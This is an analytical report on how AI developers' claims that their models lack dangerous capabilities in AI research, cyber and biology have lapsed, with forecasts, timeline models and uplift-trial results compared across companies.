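A company that acts on an expectation doesn't have to wait for slow-moving evidence, but its decision is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions. A company preparing a share offering also has legal reasons to disclose risks and commercial reasons to advertise fast progress, so the timing of the announcement may not match that of the evidence.

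Because of this determination, Anthropic plans under its own policy to record critical AI development activity, use AI to search those records for threats from staff and AI systems, and carry out ambitious security research. It has not promised to follow the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, saying it can't commit to them alone. In November, Anthropic was still evaluating the implications of the change and had promised further reports.

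### Current determinations

As of late November 2026, OpenAI and Google assess each model before or around its release, whereas Anthropic has made one determination about the whole company and others about individual models. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times. Before the 10 November filing, Anthropic had said that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

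Earlier verdicts from OpenAI and Google don't apply to their newer, stronger models. The documents to check for those are OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and the Gemini 4 Argon card, which Google DeepMind updated on 13 October. The table gives each company's previous verdict for comparison. Astra is rated Critical for cyberattacks, but its level for AI self-improvement is determined separately.

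| Developer and model | AI research determination | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, company as a whole | Threshold met, 10 November 2026 | Expected progress of future models and overall pace of research; forecasts unpublished |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Threshold not met, but "uncertain", 9 November 2026 | Model does not seem close to replacing the research staff |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Not designated as exceeding the threshold before 10 November 2026 | Card's estimate that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times |
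| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 models | Below High for AI self-improvement, July 2026 | Mixed results on debugging, kernels and small-scale training |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Needs its own verdict; see its system card | Company-wide evidence includes the "research intern" announcement and agents' continuing need for human help |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | Below both critical levels for machine-learning research, November 2025 | RE-Bench score substantially below the alert threshold |
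| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Needs its own verdict; see its model card | Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score is too old to support a claim about this model |

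## Expert panels and timeline models

Most of the developers' determinations cover existing models. To estimate how long the remaining claims will last, forecasters have tried to predict either the developers' announcements or technical milestones close to the thresholds.

### Forecasts of the announcements

In October 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing a threshold for machine-learning research by the end of 2027. FutureSearch based this on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which lists both critical levels for machine-learning research as not reached. Google was still claiming that its newest frontier model could not automate its research teams or substantially accelerate AI progress. FutureSearch initially estimated about 30%, and barely changed this after comparing Google's progress with its own forecasts for other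 laboratories.

Software probably produced the 31% forecast, since FutureSearch lets customers run questions themselves, but the company doesn't say so alongside it. It is also unclear which announcement would count. FutureSearch says that Google is well short of its alert thresholds, then gives the chance of "a reported crossing". Google could report reaching an alert threshold long before a critical level, as it did for cyber, so 31% could be too low for an alert threshold and too high for a critical level.

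A forecast can remain uncertain even after the event it concerns because of how the question is worded. OpenAI announced in September that it had built its automated research intern, but FutureSearch put the chance that this milestone had been reached at only 43%. The question requires a system described as "autonomous", and FutureSearch wasn't sure that OpenAI's announcement qualified.

FutureSearch's *Anthropic ASL-4 determination by May 2027* has clearer terms. ASL-4 is AI Safety Level 4, a tier in Anthropic's older policy. The question resolves yes if, before 21 May 2027, Anthropic publicly states that a model has crossed one of its next-tier thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. FutureSearch gives this a 78% chance. Anthropic's determination of 10 November doesn't count, because it covers the whole company and doesn't name a model.

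FutureSearch thinks Anthropic will most likely meet the terms by activating safeguards. Anthropic's roadmap targets 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its internal development, and its next risk report is due around February. The 78% is therefore mainly a forecast of how Anthropic will schedule and describe its precautions. If the company called the same measures a policy update, the answer could be no.

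One of the qualifying thresholds is for cyberattacks. Anthropic's scaling policy has no such threshold, but FutureSearch reports that the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework sorts models into cyber tiers. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in the lower tier because the model lacked autonomous, novel offensive capabilities. So in November Anthropic was still making a limited claim that its model lacked cyber capabilities, two months after OpenAI had stopped claiming that Astra lacked them.

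When Anthropic crossed its AI research threshold depends on which question is asked. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July. Anthropic made its determination on 10 November. Under FutureSearch's terms, the threshold hasn't been crossed yet.

Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, has asked about OpenAI's and Google's thresholds. In *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025), 45 forecasters expected OpenAI to report an AI at the High level in December 2028 and at the Critical level in September 2031. In an earlier Metaculus forecast, 42 people had expected High four months later than this and Critical about a year later.

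Six people answered Metaculus' *Dates that Google reports an AI reached these machine learning R&D risk* (2025) and expected Google to report both of its first levels in February 2029. This is compatible with a 31% chance by the end of 2027, but Google has since reworded both levels. The old wording of one, quoted in the prediction market *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"*, gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. All these Metaculus forecasts also predate the 2026 evidence from inside the companies.

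### From time horizons to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts milestones that don't depend on what a company announces. The first is the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The group starts from METR's time horizons and extends the trend to a horizon it judges sufficient for an automated coder. It then moves the date later to account for slower growth in computing power and staff, and earlier to account for AI speeding up its own development. A later stage of the model deals with research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. An AI system that matched the best human researchers at this could replace the remaining research staff.

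In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's enlarged task suite, added newly tested models, and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The other changes all come from METR's measurements, so they aren't independent reasons for an earlier date.

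A rough calculation shows how much the dates depend on the shape of the trend. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 10.7 more doublings. The table starts with a doubling time of four months.

| How the doubling time changes | 80% horizon reaches one working year |
|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | May 2028 |
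| Every doubling takes four months | September 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | January 2032 |

Only accelerating growth gives a date close to Kokotajlo's median, though his full model has other adjustments and the match is partly luck. The 10% steps come from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), an earlier forecast from the same project. Lifland gave accelerating growth a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%, while both gave slowing growth 10%. They argued that for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Fithian's later analysis of METR's data offers little support for this argument, because for tasks longer than 30 minutes, each doubling in length added roughly the same difficulty for AI systems.

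### The earlier method: a benchmark plus the gaps to real work

Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a method that relied less on time horizons. They first predicted when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that Google later used to test Gemini 3 Pro. They then estimated how much more AI would have to improve to do a lab's real coding work.

They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what the best person would achieve, and an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached this level in 2026. The final milestone was a "superhuman coder", which is more demanding than an automated coder. To reach it, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

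Forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates of the gaps. The table gives the medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with simple sums at the bottom. The forecast itself combined the full ranges, which were very wide, and allowed for AI speeding up progress.

| Gap between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
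| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or other supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to frontier AI work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

This method is useful because later evidence can test each gap separately. Jurkovic thought the feedback gap would take three months to close, while FutureSearch's forecasters thought it would take more than 18. In the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score to optimise. This favours the larger estimate, although the experiments tested research as well as coding.

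Lifland and Jurkovic later found an error in their code that overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way. In their example, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The error moved the median date by about nine months. Lifland's median from this method had been 2028 in April 2025, and a month later, after other changes, he revised it to 2030.

### A model without time horizons

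The newer AI Futures model has 33 parameters. Kwa, the METR researcher who estimated the productivity gains at Anthropic, found that the parameter controlling whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine this parameter's value, so he built the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

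In Kwa's model, research output is

*R* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ*

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much labour and computing power each contribute. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI has automated half of them, the same staff can get through twice as much.

More research makes AI software more efficient. Multiplying this efficiency by computing power gives effective compute, *E*, which determines how much AI can automate:

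*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₅₀)^*v*

Here *E*₅₀ is the level of effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation increases with effective compute. More automation produces more research, which completes the loop. Kwa also assumes that software improvements get harder to find.

If we take the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI had automated 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and 1/*v* is 2.85. To reach 99% automation, the ratio *f* / (1 − *f*) has to rise 165-fold, from 0.6 to 99, which requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. Kwa assumes that effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year (2.6 times from computing power and 5 times from software). At that rate, reaching 99% automation would take 5.7 years, until September 2031. In his simulations, where these growth rates change, the median date is in 2032.

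By the same calculation, AI reaches 50% automation in the summer of 2026, five years before it reaches 99%. If a developer claims only that its models don't greatly help its researchers, that claim could stop being true years before AI can do nearly all of their work.

Claims about the pace of progress depend on *α*, and on pace the model fits poorly with what METR later found at Anthropic. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an *α* of about 0.21, at which automation alone would double research output only once AI had automated 96% of the tasks. Even at 0.35, the highest value Kwa allows, AI would have to automate 86%. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, when Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of its research.

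METR's estimate of AI's contribution may be too high, or labour may matter more than Kwa assumed. AI might also help in ways the model leaves out, for example by designing experiments that need less computing power.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls its inputs educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test it against the past, because AI automated so little research before 2025. He still thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His assumptions are cautious in some respects, since he assumes AI never automates all of the work.

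### Targets, personal forecasts and expert panels

OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to CSET. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because the company may choose an ambitious date to motivate staff or impress investors. OpenAI announced an AI research intern in September 2026, the month it had targeted, but the company itself judged whether it had met that target.

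Clark puts the chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously at 30% for 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. If the first figure covers everything up to the end of 2027, the two imply a 43% chance (0.3 / 0.7) that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened already. Clark expects a demonstration on a smaller model first, because frontier models are expensive and many skilled people work on them. He doesn't expect a frontier model to do this sooner because he thinks research needs some creativity that AI hasn't yet shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency.

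A developer could also have a model capable of this and choose not to use it that way. According to UA.News, Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design and create future generations without meaningful human oversight. A developer could no longer claim inability once its model had the capability, even if Clark's event never happened.

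Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) was more sceptical about early dates. It called 80% reliability on month-long tasks unlikely by the start of 2028, and full automation unlikely to follow soon afterwards even if AI reached that milestone. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's level, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in June 2028, consistent with that forecast. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, it would reach a working month in November 2027.

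These milestones differ greatly in difficulty, so the table compares each with the developers' thresholds. The comparisons are approximate because none of the forecasters used a developer's wording.

| Milestone | Date or forecast | Nearest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern, which does tasks of a few days under human direction | Announced September 2026 | Close to OpenAI's High if it is reliable enough to serve as an engineering assistant |
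| Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | Above OpenAI's High, but below replacing a whole research staff, because people may still choose the experiments |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Near OpenAI's Critical, depending on how much people still direct it |
| Frontier model able to train its successor autonomously | About 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | Near OpenAI's Critical |
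| AI automates 99% of AI research tasks | Median in 2032 (METR) | Near the thresholds for replacing research staff |

An automated coder would help researchers far more than the mid-career engineering assistant in OpenAI's definition of High. If Kokotajlo is right that one will arrive in mid-2028, the claim that a model is below High should stop being true before then. That is earlier than December 2028, when Metaculus forecasters expected OpenAI to report that a model had reached High.

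Larger expert surveys mostly cover broader events. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The panel's first three survey waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Institute also surveys superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Most of them ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

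LEAP's results can be hard to interpret. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic pointed out that the Institute had reported estimates of how many experts would choose a scenario as if they were the probability of that scenario. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The Institute reworded its report in response.

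A forecast can depend more on how the milestone is defined than on who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human review, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Framing the same milestone differently could shift estimates by 10 to 15 years. An expert's date for human-level AI is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of when developers will no longer be able to claim that their models lack a particular capability.

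### Why new evidence may not settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement remains even when people agree on definitions. In July 2025, CSET brought together researchers, policy experts and forecasters from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. CSET described four ways automation might proceed, and they have different consequences for the two main kinds of inability claim.

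| How automation proceeds | Claim that AI hasn't greatly accelerated progress | Claim that AI can't replace the research staff |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion: each improvement speeds up the next | Lapses | Lapses soon afterwards |
| Fizzle: automation grows, but improvements get harder to find | May hold, or lapse only for a while | May lapse eventually |
| Amdahl's law: some work resists automation and holds back the rest | Lapses only if AI can do a large share of the work | Holds |
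| Expanding pie: progress keeps creating new work for people | May lapse, because research can still go very fast | Holds |

One dispute is whether labour or computing power limits research. If a shortage of chips is already delaying experiments, automating the researchers would do little to speed up research. Kwa's model lets each input partly substitute for the other, while the AI Futures model allows slightly less substitution. Kwa found that the weight given to labour had only a modest effect on his forecast dates, because both inputs grow quickly in his model. The weight would matter more if growth in computing power slowed sharply.

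Participants also disagreed about whether success on measurable tasks will carry over to the rest of research. Those expecting slower progress argued that AI is automating tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid gains may only mean it reaches the next obstacle sooner. CSET divides research work into levels, from engineering up through running experiments and generating ideas to setting strategy. In 2025 it knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and it warned that evidence about them might not appear until shortly before full automation. The poor results on open research questions in 2026 support the slower view for now, but we can't tell from them how long AI will lag on such questions.

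Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. For example, one participant might attribute a model's trouble with a mouse and keyboard to limited intelligence, while another blames poor software tools and expects rapid improvement once someone fixes them. CSET therefore doubted that new data would settle the argument in advance.

The acceleration at Anthropic has the same problem. In an explosion, the pace of progress would double before becoming much faster, but it could also double if Amdahl's law limited the speed-up. Observers could rule out any particular limit only after progress had exceeded it, and by then they would have lost much of the warning.

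### How earlier forecasts turned out

Few forecasts about thresholds have resolved, and very few people made them. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these cybersecurity risk levels* (2025) and *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these biological chemical risk levels* (2025) each had one forecaster. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

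The table also includes an incorrect FutureSearch forecast about the release of Gemini 4. The last row extrapolates from Lifland and Jurkovic's starting horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, using their doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Event or measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reports High for biology | April 2026 | July 2025 | 9 months too late |
| OpenAI reports High for cyber | 20 April 2026 | 5 February 2026, by precaution | 2.5 months too late |
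| OpenAI reports Critical for cyber | 23 April 2027 | 1 September 2026 | Nearly 8 months too late |
| Google makes Gemini 4 generally available | 15 June 2027 | 13 October 2026 | 8 months too late |
| 80% time horizon in February 2026 | 82 minutes | About 70 minutes | Slightly too high |

All four date forecasts were too late. They aren't independent, since three concern OpenAI and the same person may have made all three. Even if they were independent, and each was equally likely to be too early or too late, all four would be too late one time in 16. The Gemini forecast concerns a product release, which depends on commercial decisions as well as ability. FutureSearch's 80% range for that release began in March 2027, five months after it happened.

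The sample is also biased towards forecasts that were too late. An event that has happened by November 2026 shows that a forecast of April 2027 was too late, but nobody can show that such a forecast was too early until April 2027 has passed. Of the four forecasts, only the two for April 2026 could have missed in either direction by now.

OpenAI's caution may explain part of the forecasting error for cyber. OpenAI acted once it could no longer rule out that a model had reached High, so a forecaster who correctly predicted when models would reach that level could still have given too late a date.

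Benchmark forecasts did better. In a 2025 survey run by AI Digest, the combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her benchmark predictions had been somewhat too high and her revenue prediction much too low. The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings, but *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that OpenAI replaced the framework behind them in April, while the forecasts were still open.

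Trend forecasts also had a mixed record. METR's six-month upper bound held for the released OpenAI models that METR measured, but Mythos Preview far exceeded the AI Security Institute's cyber trend. Lifland's forecasts moved later and then earlier. In April 2025, his overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030. By the end of 2025, his median for an automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, was early 2032. By April 2026, it was mid-2030.

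The record therefore can't establish a general bias towards late dates, but it also gives no reason to treat a median as a safe deadline. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. FutureSearch's question about Anthropic closes in May 2027. Its forecast for Google and the first of Clark's probabilities can be scored at the end of 2027.

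## Why biology, cyber and AI research lapse at different times

Developers stopped ruling out dangerous capabilities in biology before they did in cyber or AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which filter requests for help with weapons and tighten security for the model's weights. The company's threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

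OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. In the system card, *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High for biology, but it treated the model as High anyway. It gave the same reason for the same decision in the *GPT-5* system card. Anthropic gave up part of its AI research claim in November, and OpenAI gave up its cyber claim in February 2026, also as a precaution.

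### What the biology tests showed

On a virology test that combines text and images, human experts average 22.1%. Opus 4 scored higher, but so had Anthropic's previous model, and the company considered the test saturated. Anthropic also set two long virology tasks. It treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4, with up to five attempts, scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.

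Other results supported the claim of inability. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessors and well below the threshold of 27.

Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had judged that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below both thresholds, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic decided it was too close to 2.8. This seems reasonable for such small groups. Each score had a stated range of 13 points either way, and taking the two scores at opposite ends of their ranges gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3.

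OpenAI's scores were just as mixed. All the models it compared beat the average human score of 40% on virology troubleshooting. On questions about tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work, the models beat the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but did not beat the experts' consensus score (80%). On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, they scored below the median expert. OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of the High threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model over it even if no single one looked important.

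Few developers had tested whether models help people. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one trial among seven developers in July 2025. That was the Anthropic trial just described, which tested planning on paper.

By late 2025 there was little doubt about models' knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that every frontier model the institute tested answered troubleshooting questions better than human experts. Non-experts who used a model to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet.

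The remaining doubt concerned physical work. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills and judgement, partly because the model gave wrong details that could set even semi-experienced people back months. Most experts Anthropic surveyed considered tacit knowledge important, though some thought it was overrated as a barrier.

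### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The others also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

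The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Among the individual tasks, the clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. More people with models than without also progressed on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

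Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors that are hard for novices to notice. AISI had also found that models could look up DNA sequences but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% give no sign that models help novices. But they are weak evidence that models don't help, which is what a developer has to show, because the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the low rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance would require about 300 people in each group, four times as many as they had.

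A claim can lapse without anyone demonstrating uplift. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections for a model unless the company had determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. Knowledge tests could no longer establish this, and no laboratory result was available to replace them.

The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 is just under the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but this doesn't vindicate Opus 4, because Anthropic's figure compares scores for written plans and the trial's compares rates of success in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. They removed some obstacles by supplying the materials and the laboratory, but their novices had only four hours of training in using models, and a determined attacker might learn to use them much better.

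AISI's own laboratory studies are more worrying. They found that novices can succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in growing cells. AISI gives no figures for its result, and keener participants may have both used the model more and worked harder.

Anthropic said in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In July 2026, it was still treating its new model Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons.

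### Five differences between the domains

The domains differ in five ways that affect the level of ability evaluators draw out (*s*), the safety margin (*m*), the threshold (*T*), or who can check them.

**Testing the harmful act.** Evaluators can't have novices build and release a biological weapon, so they have to use substitutes, and *m* has to cover the gap between the substitute and the real thing. Even the substitutes are slow. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours of work in total, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. By then Anthropic had moved on to Opus 4.6. In cyber, evaluators can cheaply let a model attack real software or a simulated network. AI research is lawful and goes on in the developer's offices every day, so the developer can observe it directly. But a research project takes days or weeks, and a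 change in the pace of progress takes months to measure.

Developers can train models more easily on tasks whose results can be checked quickly. A program can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, participants waited up to 24 hours for the sequence of DNA they had assembled, and they had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth. Some biology is easier to check, such as designing molecular sequences on a computer. Anthropic attributed most of Opus 4's improvement on its virology tasks to this kind of design. In AI research, developers can automatically score how fast code runs but not how good a research question is.

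There is little direct evidence that this signal causes the difference between domains. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* attributes that model's relative weakness in cyber and biology partly to Anthropic having avoided relevant training. If so, developers can delay a lapse by choosing what to train on.

**Help or autonomous action.** A model meets the biology thresholds by helping a person, who does everything the model can't. OpenAI's cyber levels mostly describe automated attacks, and the most demanding AI research thresholds require a model to replace whole teams. *T* is lower in biology because a model can be very useful to someone long before it can do the entire job.

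Even with a capable model, an attacker still needs laboratory skill and materials in biology, a way past active defenders in cyber, and large amounts of computing power in AI research. These obstacles don't change what the model can do, but they affect how large a safety margin a developer wants. In its rules for securing model weights, Google says that defences against some weapons in the category that includes biology are difficult to build, but it expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from cyberattacks. A developer that accepts this reasoning should stop claiming inability earlier in biology than in cyber, given equally strong evidence.

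Access to the evidence differs between the three fields. Outside testers can run hacking tests on any model they can use, and organisations sometimes notice when someone breaks in. In biology, developers and governments keep much of the evidence secret. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results, and for nuclear risks it relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Developers hold most of the evidence about whether their models can automate AI research.

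This last arrangement makes outside checks hard, but it also reduces the margin the developer needs. Google points out that attackers may try harder than its evaluators to draw out a model's harmful abilities, but it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. Google's own progress is therefore fairly good evidence of what its models can contribute to that research.

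| | Biology | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the harmful act | Not possible; laboratory substitutes take months | Cheap, on real software and simulated networks | Possible inside the company, but slow |
| Automatic signal for training | For design on a computer, but not for bench work | For most steps of an attack | For engineering, but not for open questions |
| What the threshold requires | Help to people with little expertise | Mostly autonomous attacks at OpenAI; harm from uplift at Google | Mostly replacing staff or speeding up progress; OpenAI's High requires an assistant |
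| Other limits on harm | Laboratory skill and materials | Defended networks | Computing power |
| Who holds the evidence | Developers and governments | Developers, outside testers and victims | Mostly the developer |
| First lapse | May 2025, by precaution | February 2026, by precaution | November 2026, for Anthropic as a whole |

### How well the differences explain the order

The biology claim lapsed first, even though the training signal should make cyber ability grow fastest. The threshold *T* was low in biology and the margin *m* had to be large, so the claim lapsed once models did well on written tests, whether or not they could get a novice through the laboratory work. In cyber, *T* was higher and developers could keep replacing saturated tests with harder ones. AI research has the highest threshold, replacing a research staff, and the developer needs the smallest margin to judge it.

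If this is right, developers in domains where direct tests are quick should be able to say whether a model has the capability soon after the first lapse, while those in domains where tests are slow should stay at "cannot rule out" for much longer. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level to believing that it had. No developer has made a comparable announcement about biology.

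The claim that models are below the next biology threshold has also lasted longer. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, from June 2026, places Claude Mythos 5 below this threshold, but calls this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Opus 5 below the threshold in July. OpenAI's claim that its models were below its highest cyber threshold had lapsed by September, so the order in which the biology and cyber claims lapsed was reversed at the second threshold. This comparison is loose because the companies and their definitions differ.

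OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is harder to explain. Like the biology thresholds, it requires only that a model help people, yet in July 2026 OpenAI still placed its GPT-5.6 models below it. This may be because a novice in a laboratory gains from basic instructions, while an OpenAI researcher gains little from an assistant weaker than the mid-career engineer in the level's definition. That is plausible, but it adds a sixth factor to an explanation that already has five. The claims for three domains can lapse in only six orders, and anyone free to decide how much each factor counts could explain nearly all of them.

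### Thresholds and caution as a rival explanation

The order may mainly reflect where developers put their thresholds and how cautious they were. The best evidence comes from Google, which at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After further analysis, Google concluded that the model had reached only the alert threshold. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of critical levels to focus on the most serious threats. Two months later, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even the alert threshold.

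Gemini 3 Pro was no weaker than Deep Think. It did notably better on questions about assembling DNA, and its virology troubleshooting score was not significantly different. Google says its revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, which may be true, but Google's inability claim became stronger because of that revision.

The May date also partly reflects when Anthropic finished building its safeguards, since a company with safeguards ready loses little by acting early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began implementing the protections before any model required them, because it expected that one soon would. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting on ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence.

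A developer can also claim that its model falls short of a level it has barely described. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4 although its policy didn't publicly define that level. Anthropic did describe the biological risk it had in mind, which was that a model could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources, but it called its work on that risk preliminary.

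General caution can't fully explain why biology and cyber differ, because OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology but below High for cyber in the same document and under the same framework. OpenAI might still have been more cautious about biology in particular, with good reason, since a pandemic is harder to contain than most cyberattacks. That caution would then result from one of the five differences rather than being a separate explanation.

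If the cyber threshold had also been only meaningful help to a novice, developers could probably have kept claiming that their models fell below it for at least a few months after they gave up the biology claim. In RAND's study, novices with a chatbot from August 2025 still struggled with the harder hacking exercises, so developers had an easy-to-run test that people failed even with a model's help. This wording would have shortened the gap between the two lapses, but probably wouldn't have reversed their order.

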